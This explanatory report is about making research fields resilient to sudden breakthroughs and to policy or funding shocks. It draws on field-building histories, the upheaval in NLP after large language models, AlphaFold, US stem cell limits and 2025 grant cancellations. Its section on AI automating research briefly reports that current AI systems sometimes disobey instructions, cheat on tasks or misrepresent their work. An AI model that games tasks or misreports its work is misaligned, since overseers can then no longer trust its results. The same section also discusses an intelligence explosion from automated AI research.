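# Planning a research field to withstand sudden breakthroughs and policy shocks

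## What does a plan for a research field contain, and what can upset it?

A research field is a body of people and institutions that work on common questions and build on one another's results. Some fields grow without a plan, while others owe much to field-building, the deliberate work of creating or enlarging a field through people, money, institutions and shared questions. Field-builders are mostly foundations, universities and the researchers themselves. They usually agree on the questions first, then train researchers and found centres, and only after that try to influence governments or a profession. A plan in which each stage depends on the one before is called a staged roadmap. It often runs for ten years or more, during which a technical breakthrough can make the field's questions obsolete, a new government can lose interest in its advice, or a main funder can withdraw.

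### What a field consists of

The Bridgespan Group, a US non-profit that advises foundations and charities, has tried to list the parts. Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues (2020), in *Field Building for Population-Level Change*, looked at more than 35 fields, interviewed over 30 field leaders and arrived at five characteristics. Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig (2026), in *Field Building on Multiple Timescales*, work with six:

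- a knowledge base, meaning the research that shows how large a problem is and what stands in the way of solving it
- actors, the individuals and organisations in the field
- a field-level agenda, the main lines of work that those actors pursue together
- infrastructure, such as regular meetings, technical help and intermediaries that pool money and pass it on
- resources, which include introductions and other help in kind as well as money
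- public-sector systems, the part of government with which the field has to work (the addition of 2026)

Farnham and colleagues had social causes in mind, such as tobacco control and bail reform, and they expressly exclude academic study. Their list carries over to a research field reasonably well if journals and doctoral programmes count as infrastructure. Their findings about how fields progress may not, but their finding that the parts depend on each other still matters here. Money and infrastructure make the research, the people and the agenda possible, and all five parts matured at roughly the same rate in the fields they studied. Damage to one part is therefore likely to affect others.

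### How people have built fields

For research fields proper, the fullest comparison is *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a US funder now named Coefficient Giving. It covers eight histories. Four are of fields in or near science and medicine (bioethics, geriatrics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics), and four are of political and intellectual movements (neoliberalism, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the American conservative legal movement). Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. For an academic field, they are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and open calls for proposals.

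Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. In the 1960s heart transplants and other new procedures, together with scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised ethical questions. American doctors' organisations mostly left these alone, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations paid much of the cost of two early institutes, the Hastings Center (1969) and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics (1971), which between them hired scholars, ran workshops and classes, built a library and started the field's leading journal. When government commissions and courts needed guidance in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the available experts. Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they "got lucky" in how much that achieved. A comparison with Europe supports his view that luck played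 a part. According to the historian Robert Baker, whom he quotes, the same medical inventions reached Europe, but medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists kept a secondary role.

Building geriatrics took more money and more time. The John A. Hartford Foundation began to focus almost entirely on the field in the early 1980s and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million, or about $15 million a year. It paid for centres, doctoral students, retraining and curricula, and worked with its grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some of these projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation.

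Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, proposed tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. He and his allies wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the chemists whose support they needed. The chemists shut them out. When large federal support for nanotechnology came in 2003, under President George W. Bush, it went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and Drexler largely missed out. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, similarly antagonized cryobiologists. Muehlhauser cautions that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

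The conservative legal movement in the United States is a good example of a change of course. Its first public-interest law firms worked region by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of this in a report for the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations then withdrew money from the activities he had criticised. By the 1990s they were funding the Federalist Society, a network of students and lawyers, and a second generation of law firms that had much more success at the Supreme Court. Steven Teles, the movement's historian, credits "spread betting combined with feedback and learning" rather than grand planning.

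These histories are fairly weak evidence. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as he saw it in 2016, and partly because good sources existed, which favours fields that grew large enough to attract historians. He read or skimmed the sources, meant to spend under ten hours on the legal movement, and warns that everything outside bioethics is "even more likely to be mistaken". Nobody knows how bioethics would have fared without its funders. He also says that the ordinary methods "often work", but he did not count the workshops and centres that led nowhere. A planner can learn from the cases that these methods can succeed, and get some idea of how long success takes, but cannot estimate the odds of success.

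### How long the parts take

The lead time of a piece of work is the time between starting it and its first useful result. Muehlhauser's histories yield figures for centres and disciplines. Neither he nor Bridgespan gives figures for a workshop or a PhD, so the first two rows below are ordinary planning assumptions.

| Undertaking | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 6 to 12 months | Assumption |
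| PhD | 4 to 6 years | Assumption |
| Research centre | About 3 years to a full staff, about 7 to a document that changes practice | Kennedy Institute, from Muehlhauser |
| Academic discipline | 12 to 30 years, sometimes more | Bioethics teaching, geriatrics and law and economics, from Muehlhauser |

The Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of opening. One of its early hires was the main author of the 1978 Belmont Report, among the most influential documents in the field. In the wider field, a 1972 survey found that none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics; in 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, began in Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s but entered the mainstream of academic law only in the 1980s. These are all successes, so a planner should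 treat their timescales as the fast end of the range. Some fields in Farnham and colleagues' sample were still in the earliest phase after decades.

### An invented field

A hypothetical field that studies the risks of an emerging technology has 40 researchers and $10 million a year, or $250,000 per researcher with all costs included. Its roadmap has three stages and depends on a dozen assumptions.

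| Stage | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One, years 1 to 3: define the questions | $30 million | The technology changes slowly enough that the questions of year 1 still matter in year 4. The 40 researchers can agree on an agenda. Neighbouring disciplines take the questions seriously. Funders keep paying before there are results. |
| Two, years 4 to 7: train people and found centres | $40 million | The questions from stage one are still worth a five-year PhD. Good students apply and can expect jobs. Universities will host the centres. Funders commit for longer than a single grant. |
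| Three, years 8 to 12: advise governments | $50 million | Governments have not yet settled the main rules. Officials want outside advice. The people from stage two are still in the field. The breakthrough that the advice concerns still lies ahead. |

None of the twelve assumptions is foolish. Suppose that each has a 90 per cent chance of holding and that they are independent. The chance that all four in stage one hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. For the first two stages together it is 43 per cent, and for the whole roadmap it is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. These figures are not a forecast, because the assumptions are surely linked and a broken one does not always wreck a stage. One funder's departure would break several at once, and if all twelve stood or fell together, the chance that they all hold would be 90 per cent. But the calculation shows how a planner can be comfortable with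 every line of a roadmap and still have little reason to expect all of it to happen.

A delay in one stage also delays the later ones. If the researchers need five years to agree on their questions instead of three, advice to governments begins in year 10, and governments will have acted without it. Even on schedule, the stages are poorly timed. A student who starts a five-year PhD at the beginning of year 4 finishes at the end of year 8, a year after the advising begins. A centre that opens at the same time and develops as quickly as the Kennedy Institute did has its staff by the end of year 6 and produces its equivalent of the Belmont Report at the end of year 10.

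The plan also produces trained people and research centres before it produces advice. By the end of year 7, the field has spent $70 million of its $120 million and has not yet advised anyone. The trained people and partly developed centres it has by then may be useful for other things, though how useful depends on what has gone wrong.

### Kinds of shock

It helps to sort the possible shocks in four ways, because each calls for different preparation.

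Three kinds of shock, distinguished by source, can upset a plan. A capability jump is a technical advance much larger or earlier than the plan assumed. A policy shock is an abrupt change in law, government priorities or public funding that alters what a field can do. A funding shock is a sudden loss or surge of money, public or private. One event can be two of these at once. For example, when governments cut foreign aid in 2025, the policy shock was also a funding shock for charities. The Skoll Foundation responded by setting up what Nothmann and colleagues describe as a "pivot fund" to keep its grantees going while they rethought their work.

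Shocks can help a field as well as harm it, though the word suggests loss. New medical capabilities created the demand for bioethics. The stagflation of the 1970s discredited the reigning view in economics and opened a policy window, a short period in which politically impossible decisions become possible. Neoliberal economists had an alternative ready because they had spent some three decades developing their ideas. They also had rich backers who stood to gain, which Muehlhauser thinks may be the biggest single reason for their success. Even a favourable shock can hurt a field that is unprepared for it, or enrich neighbouring fields, as the federal nanotechnology money did. It can also upset a timetable. In 2005 Freedom to Marry, a US campaign organisation, led work on a roadmap to nationwide same-sex marriage within 15 to 25 years, and the Supreme Court ruled for it after ten.

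Some shocks come with years of warning and others with none. The date of an election is known in advance, though not the result, and a careful funder announces its exit several grants ahead. A laboratory result or a bankruptcy may come without notice. Whether the warning is long enough depends on how long the response takes. Six months is enough to hold a workshop but far too little to train anyone.

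The last question is whether the change can be undone. A shock can be reversed without repairing the damage it caused. In the United States, organisations that worked on preventing teenage pregnancy went to court over sudden cuts to a federal programme and, as Farnham and colleagues recount, won the money back. In the invented field, funding might also be fully restored after a two-year gap, but by then the doctoral students would have taken other jobs. Laws tend to be harder to reverse than budgets. The early statutes and court decisions that bioethicists influenced still have an outsized effect, so a field that misses the chance to influence a law while it is being drafted may wait a long time for another.

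### Risk, deep uncertainty and three ways to prepare

Some of what can go wrong is ordinary risk, which planners can handle without a special method because past cases give usable probabilities. If one doctoral student in five drops out, a centre that needs 20 graduates can admit 25 and will usually end up within two or three of its target.

The date of a breakthrough is a different sort of problem because it is deeply uncertain. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. Suppose one respected expert gives a 70 per cent chance that the breakthrough comes before year 8 and another gives 5 per cent. A planner can average these to 37.5 per cent, but that assumes the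 two experts' models deserve equal trust, which is the point in dispute.

Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013), in *Adapt or Perish*, distinguish four ways to plan for such conditions. Resistance means preparing for the worst case. Resilience means making sure the system recovers quickly whatever happens. Static robustness aims to reduce vulnerability across the widest possible range of conditions, and dynamic robustness, or flexibility, means planning to change course as conditions change. In this report, a robust plan is one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. Flexibility is the ability to alter the plan later, and a hedge is an action that limits the loss if a less expected future arrives. In *Adapt or Perish*, analysts add hedges to repair a plan after running it through many scenarios and finding the combinations of conditions in which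 it fails.

For the invented field, teaching students statistics and experimental design alongside the current version of the technology would be a robust choice, because those skills would stay useful if the technology changed. Reviewing grants every two years would add flexibility. Spending $500,000 a year, 5 per cent of the budget, on draft advice for governments from year 1 would hedge against early legislation. If no early law came, most of the $3.5 million spent by the end of year 7 would have bought very little.

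These aims can conflict. Two-year grants make it easy to redirect money, but hard to promise a student five years of support. Robustness also has a limit. In a second *Adapt or Perish* (2015), Walker warns that even a fixed plan built to cope with a range of futures may fail if the real future falls outside that range.

Bridgespan advises funders to stop treating the near, medium and long term as a sequence. Nothmann and colleagues give funders a question for each. For the near term, what would prevent the field from progressing if nobody dealt with it now? The work this calls for includes propping up key organisations, coordinating a rapid response and acting when opportunities arise. For the medium term, three to seven years, what would strengthen the field's foundations and the relationships among its members? For the long term, how should the whole system work? Not every funder has to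 work on all three, and the balance can shift.

The article's evidence is a set of success stories, and three of the foundations in it, Skoll, Nellie Mae and Pisces, also fund Bridgespan's work on field-building. One of the stories does include a failure. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its work on tobacco in the early 1990s with policy analysis and state coalitions. Teenage smoking rose over the next five years, and the foundation then widened its efforts to public opinion and a national campaign. The invented field could follow the same advice by letting its stages overlap, with a few doctoral students in year 2 and a few conversations with officials in year 3. That would slow stage one somewhat, but if a shock came in year 6, the field would have some students on their way to graduating and would know some people in government.

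## What happens to a field when a breakthrough overtakes its research?

The invented field's roadmap assumes that the questions its researchers choose in year 1 will still matter in year 4. In 2018 many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, could have assumed the same about their own questions, and they would have been wrong within a few years. NLP researchers described what happened in two sets of interviews. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and checked their accounts against authorship, citations and vocabulary in the field's main archive of papers. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an oral history.

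### How language models overtook language processing

Before 2018, researchers in natural language processing mostly worked on separate tasks, such as translating text, sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or labelling parts of speech. They measured progress on benchmarks, which are shared tests with a fixed dataset and score. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a model trained on a large body of text that researchers could adapt to many of these tasks. It broke one record after another, and Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that people dropped a great many projects. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could take on a new task from a few lines of ordinary language. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years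 of a student's work in a month.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that a rival's result quite often ends a single project, but that ChatGPT ended entire types of research. At a leading conference a week after the release, people asked each other what was left to work on.

Systems built for a single task lost most of their value. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to focus on sentiment classification, which sorts sentences by the emotion they express, but now considers it peripheral. Datasets also became obsolete faster. Researchers spent about 20 years improving their scores on part-of-speech tagging, but Gururaja and colleagues were told that newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months. Some of their interviewees spoke of "solving NLP", but when asked what this meant, most made the narrower claim that researchers can solve a dataset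 but rarely or never a problem.

Specialised training lost value mainly for students partway through a dissertation. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, saw students ahead of him change direction abruptly because their topics were no longer intellectually interesting. Some linguists had already left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them.

Several of the field's older questions became more interesting. McCoy points out that linguists can now test by experiment some questions they used to debate as philosophy. Skill in measurement also kept its value. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers. A finding like that may hold for only one generation of models, but a researcher who knows how to construct such a test can do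 it again for the next. A researcher who knows a language and its speakers well can do the same. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gives the example of a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie, which would baffle most people in India if it were translated literally into Hindi. Bali became much more interested in models that work within a culture.

Researchers with secure jobs, money or early warning seem to have adapted most easily. Callison-Burch had tenure, and his experience with GPT-3 had prepared him two years before ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which has more resources than most university laboratories and released its own open language model in 2024. Nazneen Rajani had less choice. She recalls that her employer, the AI company Hugging Face, dismissed part of its research team and told her to pick one of two kinds of model-building if she wanted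 to stay. She helped to reproduce ChatGPT in open form and later founded a company. Doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan knew nobody who quit, though some became cynical or were slow to act.

His impression is weak evidence about how many people left. Gururaja and colleagues included only researchers with at least three publications in the area, most of them at North American institutions, and they acknowledge that their sample consists of people who succeeded and stayed. Quanta Magazine also spoke mostly to people with good positions. Neither source would be likely to include someone who gave up a doctorate in 2023.

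The field as a whole kept growing throughout this period, from 715 different authors in its archive in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Public interest also arrived suddenly. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, counted only five working days in the first half of 2023 when the media did not contact her, and Callison-Burch was invited to testify before Congress. The invented field plans to leave advising governments until last, but in NLP the demand for advice jumped just as many researchers had lost their research questions.

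Veteran interviewees had seen upheavals before, when statistical methods displaced hand-written rules and when neural networks displaced older statistical methods. Gururaja and colleagues found a common pattern in these accounts. After a key paper, researchers rush to apply the new method to every task they can think of, which is easy and likely to succeed. Once the obvious applications run out, more of them study the method's flaws, such as bias, opacity and wasteful use of data, until somebody finds a new method and the cycle begins again. A field that cannot compete in the initial rush can still prepare for the period of criticism that follows.

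Researchers converged on the same thing more in the latest cycle than in earlier ones. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 per cent in a single year. Not every paper that cites BERT uses it, but the figure gives some idea of how many people a replacement would affect at once.

### AlphaFold and the structure of proteins

Structural biologists study the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which largely determine what proteins do. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years, so other researchers try to predict it from the protein's chemical sequence. They have competed every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, then score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the experimental shape.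 At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiment for many proteins.

Rival methods for predicting the shape of a single protein lost much of their value, as the single-task systems did in language processing. But AlphaFold 2's success made the Protein Data Bank more valuable. Experimenters had been filling this public archive since 1971, and AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 of its structures. Experimental skill also stayed useful. AlphaFold 2 typically gave one fixed shape, which didn't show how a protein moves or how it behaves when a drug binds to it. Experimenters could start from a prediction when interpreting their own measurements, and they still had to check the most important predictions.

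The two fields fared differently partly because their data served different purposes. Most NLP benchmarks existed to rank systems, and a benchmark can no longer do that when every system scores 98 per cent. The protein archive records the structures of proteins found in nature, so its entries remain true and useful however well a computer predicts them. A planner funding a dataset could ask whether anyone would still want it after a system had scored perfectly on it.

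### What it costs to change topic

When a breakthrough takes away a field's questions, its researchers have to move to others, and economists have tried to measure how difficult that move is. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied special calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists who considered applying had to weigh the chance of funding against the difficulty of changing direction.

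Myers measured that change with an algorithm that rates two documents as highly similar if both frequently use the same rare terms. He compared each scientist's earlier publications with the aims of each call and looked at who applied. After allowing for the likely number of competitors, he calculated how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity. One standard deviation of similarity was worth about as much to a scientist as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding.

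A standard deviation here is a small change of topic. In the article's appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. A project on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away than the dengue project, though most outsiders would call it the same line of work.

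The published dollar estimates are harder to use because they describe the change in different ways. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, says a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 per cent change, which is more than the NIH gives under any of its common types of grant. The raw pattern of applications also suggests that money is a weak incentive to change direction. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top one per cent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile, and money had much less effect.

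Winning a grant did temporarily change what scientists worked on. To isolate the effect, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years. The calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted funding, so Myers does not conclude that such funding is a waste.

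The fourfold ratio is surely too pessimistic for the invented field. If the field had to offer four times its usual $250,000 to each person who changed direction, its budget would support 10 researchers instead of 40. But biomedical scientists own equipment that can cost more than $100,000 apiece, while a researcher who works mainly with a computer has less to replace. The scientists in Myers's data could also stay on topics that still brought in grants, whereas many NLP researchers changed direction within months of ChatGPT, without any special payment, because staying had become the worse option. Myers's estimate is therefore a better guide to the price of moving people before a breakthrough than after it.

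He also observes that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change their laboratories' focus. Grants are for producing results, and a scientist learning a new subject produces few. The invented field could set aside a year's salary for anyone whose topic collapses. Covering a quarter of its researchers would cost $2.5 million, a large but conceivable sum.

Changing discipline early in a career also has drawbacks. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programmes outside their earlier discipline. After controlling for academic record and demographics, the average change of discipline was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15.0 per cent. Students who changed discipline and were admitted were also 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate in any given period. If the chance of graduating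 were constant over time and nobody dropped out, this would lengthen an average time to graduation of five years to about 5.6.

The study found no reliable sign that those who moved made up for this with more influential publications, either on average or among the most successful. These results are associations and may not hold at other institutions. The true penalty after enrolment may well be larger, since admissions committees presumably turned away some who would have struggled most. Still, a training programme can plan for a seven-month delay. A new field has to recruit from other disciplines anyway, and it could offer such students an extra year of funding from the start.

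### When AI does the research itself

Language models and AlphaFold took over tasks that researchers had been studying. An AI system that can design and run experiments takes over part of the researcher's own job, and this has gone furthest in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, but they now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. By August the company judged that they were completing 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision. Systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety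 research, and an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference.

Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The authors are frank about the weaknesses, though. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Systems with high benchmark scores may not make anybody more productive. One safety problem and one workshop paper are also too little evidence to show how systems would perform on research whose answers nobody can readily check.

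How much AI would speed up a field depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 for coding, running experiments and analysis, and 40 for choosing the question, collecting outside data and checking the results. If AI does the 60 days' work in 6, the project takes 46 days and the field moves about 2.2 times as fast. If people need 10 more days to check the AI's work, the project takes 56 days and the field moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the field would move at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 days of work would remain.

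Chan and colleagues think that AI research could eventually escape this sort of limit, because better systems would do more of the remaining work and then help to build their successors. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on what they call the returns to research effort, *r*. Each new advance tends to need more research labour than the last. If research is fully automated and *r* is above 1, the supply of AI labour grows fast enough to outpace this rising difficulty and progress speeds up, but if *r* is below 1 the acceleration fades. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and a shortage of computing power or the months needed to train a large model could slow progress.

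This would probably affect other fields later and less evenly. A programmer can test a software change within minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for a culture to grow. In a field that depends on patients, field surveys or negotiations with officials, those parts of the work would limit how fast the research moves, and the people who can do them would become more valuable.

### Do training programmes lose their value?

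A programme that mainly teaches students to operate the current method will lose value after a breakthrough of either kind. Much of what it teaches may also become quicker to learn. Some researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that shared software had already cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks, and that students with no computer science background could build language applications by writing instructions for a model.

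Programmes that teach people to judge research could become more valuable. If AI systems produce more results, and some are wrong or dishonest, a field needs more people who can identify those results. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of AI research, they may lose the expertise to notice and correct problems. Most researchers learned to judge experiments by running many themselves, so a programme that hands the routine work to AI may produce graduates who cannot check that work. The invented field could require each student to carry out one or two studies by hand, although this would be slower.

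A student's options also depend on when the breakthrough comes. If it comes at the end of year 6, a student who began at the start of year 4 has had three years of training and has two left. That is enough for a new thesis on a related question, provided the funding is tied to the student and not to the original project. Guaranteeing students' salaries for five years and reviewing their topics after two would give them some security without committing the field to a subject that may disappear.

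### Rules for an agenda, and the case for specialists

The cases suggest that a research agenda should fund durable questions, replaceable methods and transferable skills, though each of these principles is harder to apply than it sounds.

A question is more likely to last if it does not mention a method. The invented field might ask how an outsider can tell whether the technology is safe to use, and treat any particular test as a temporary answer. A simple check is to imagine that a system performs the current task perfectly tomorrow, and to ask whether anyone would still want the answer. "How does a model arrive at its answer?" and "How does this protein move when a drug binds to it?" pass. "Is this review favourable?" fails, and "What shape does this protein have?" largely fails. The check is much easier to apply in hindsight, since Potts worked on questions that his whole field had thought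 central. Very broad questions are safe from breakthroughs partly because nobody can finish them, which makes them poor subjects for a doctorate. The field would have to break them into pieces that a student can complete in a few years, and some of those pieces will be vulnerable to breakthroughs.

To be able to replace its methods, a field needs data and measurements that do not depend on them. The organisers of CASP, for example, could score AlphaFold 2 in the same way as every earlier entry. In NLP, shared software made it easy to switch from one model to the next, but it also helped everyone to adopt the same model at once and made unconventional work harder by comparison. According to some of the researchers in the study by Gururaja and colleagues, funders wanted quick benchmark results and gave little money to ideas that did not perform well immediately. As a result, these researchers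 said, the field neglected neural networks, which later overtook it, until 2011. The invented field could keep 4 of its 40 researchers on approaches that the majority considers unpromising. This would cost $1 million a year, and most of that money would probably produce nothing.

The evidence for transferable skills is mixed. Julie Kallini, who began a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, told Quanta Magazine that she made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning so that she wouldn't depend on a passing trend. Those fundamentals remained useful after the change from BERT to ChatGPT. Knowledge of linguistics is just as general, yet some people who had it felt unwanted in the field. A skill transfers only if someone working nearby has a use for it. Myers's results also suggest that researchers move to nearby topics far more readily than to distant ones. An agenda that includes several neighbouring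 questions would give them nearby work to move to, whereas ten copies of the same project would leave them all without that option.

All three rules favour breadth, which reduces output in the years when no breakthrough comes. Suppose that a specialist produces 10 units of useful research if the current methods last, but only 2 if a breakthrough overtakes them, while a generalist produces 8 and 6 respectively. If *p* is the probability of a breakthrough, the specialist's expected output is 10 − 8*p* and the generalist's is 8 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, and the generalist's is higher when *p* is above that. The two experts who disagreed earlier about a breakthrough before year 8 would therefore also disagree about whether to train specialists or generalists.

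| Chance of a breakthrough | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (one expert) | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| 37.5 per cent (their average) | 7.0 | 7.25 |
| 70 per cent (the other expert) | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The payoffs are invented, and a field whose specialists could move easily would have a higher break-even point. But the calculation shows that a planner who thinks a breakthrough is unlikely should still train mostly specialists.

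It also leaves out how specialists benefit others. Experimenters who had each spent years on a few proteins built the archive that AlphaFold 2 learned from, and Bali could see what was wrong with the translated maths problem because she knew the people who would have to read it. A field of only generalists could change direction more easily, but it might have much less of this kind of data and knowledge to use.

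## What happens to a field when policy or funding changes abruptly?

A policy or funding shock usually leaves a field's research questions as good as they were but takes away the money or permission to work on them. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on many language researchers, who kept their salaries but lost their research questions. Researchers who lose funding or permission look for another funder, another country or another way to describe the same work. How well they manage depends a good deal on what they had in place before the shock.

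### The stem cell limits of 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained them by destroying embryos, and on 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal support for the work. Federal agencies could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. Private donors and state governments could still pay for either. The policy was formally a gain, because the government had never funded such research before. But the previous administration had raised researchers' hopes by inviting proposals, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them of little use for treating patients.

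To estimate the policy's effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many American and foreign articles cited 16 important early articles on these cells each year. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American researchers had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not apply to. Suppose American output, relative to foreign output, falls from 100 to 90 in RNA interference and from 100 to 54 in stem cells. The first fall presumably has a cause other than the policy, so the policy's effect is the drop from 90 to 54, a loss of 40 per cent.

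The estimated shortfall was 35 to 40 per cent, most of it in the first three years. American output was almost 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Output from researchers at the top 25 American universities was 33 per cent below the expected level on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. At other institutions it was 46 per cent below and had not fully recovered when the data ended.

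Private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. State money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005. Articles with foreign co-authors were also affected less than purely American ones.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, by contrast found no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 articles on these cells up to 2010 and found American authors on 34 per cent of them, the same share as in RNA interference. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 articles on these cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, and almost all of the total was therefore published after the worst of the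 lag. Both studies find an early lag and a recovery. The lag matters more to a planner, because a doctoral student or young professor in 2002 could not wait until 2007 for the field to recover.

Vakili and colleagues also show where the research moved. States provided $250 million in 2007 alone, and publications rose in the states that funded the research early and fell in those that never did. Nearly 30 per cent of American scientists' articles on these cells had foreign co-authors. In this field, Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two unrestricted fields.

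Some researchers may have moved to a neighbouring subject. When Furman and colleagues compared American research on human embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found that the embryonic work fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They suspect that scientists switched easily between the two. If so, the estimate of 35 to 40 per cent overstates the loss to stem cell research as a whole.

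### A pause on virus experiments

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which alter a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It followed a long dispute over experiments on bird flu and a series of accidents at government laboratories. According to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, the pause halted 21 projects, but five on influenza and five on MERS later received exemptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals.

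The pause affected too few projects for a comparison like Furman and colleagues' to be of much use. It lasted just over three years, which is most of a doctorate, and nobody could have known at the start how long it would last. During it, researchers had a chance of an exemption if they could show that their work helped to prepare for an outbreak. Researchers who expect such a pause in their field can at least write down in advance which projects they would defend first, and why.

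### The cancelled grants of 2025

The stem cell limits applied to one line of research, but in 2025 the Trump administration reviewed grants across much of the federal research budget. Agencies searched grant documents for words connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), climate change and other subjects that the president opposed, and cancelled the grants they found. The NIH alone cancelled more than 4,000 trials, training programmes and research projects, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which gives one side's account in a lawsuit on behalf of researchers. The searches were so crude that the National Science Foundation cancelled a project on the diversity of leaves and aquatic insects, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026).

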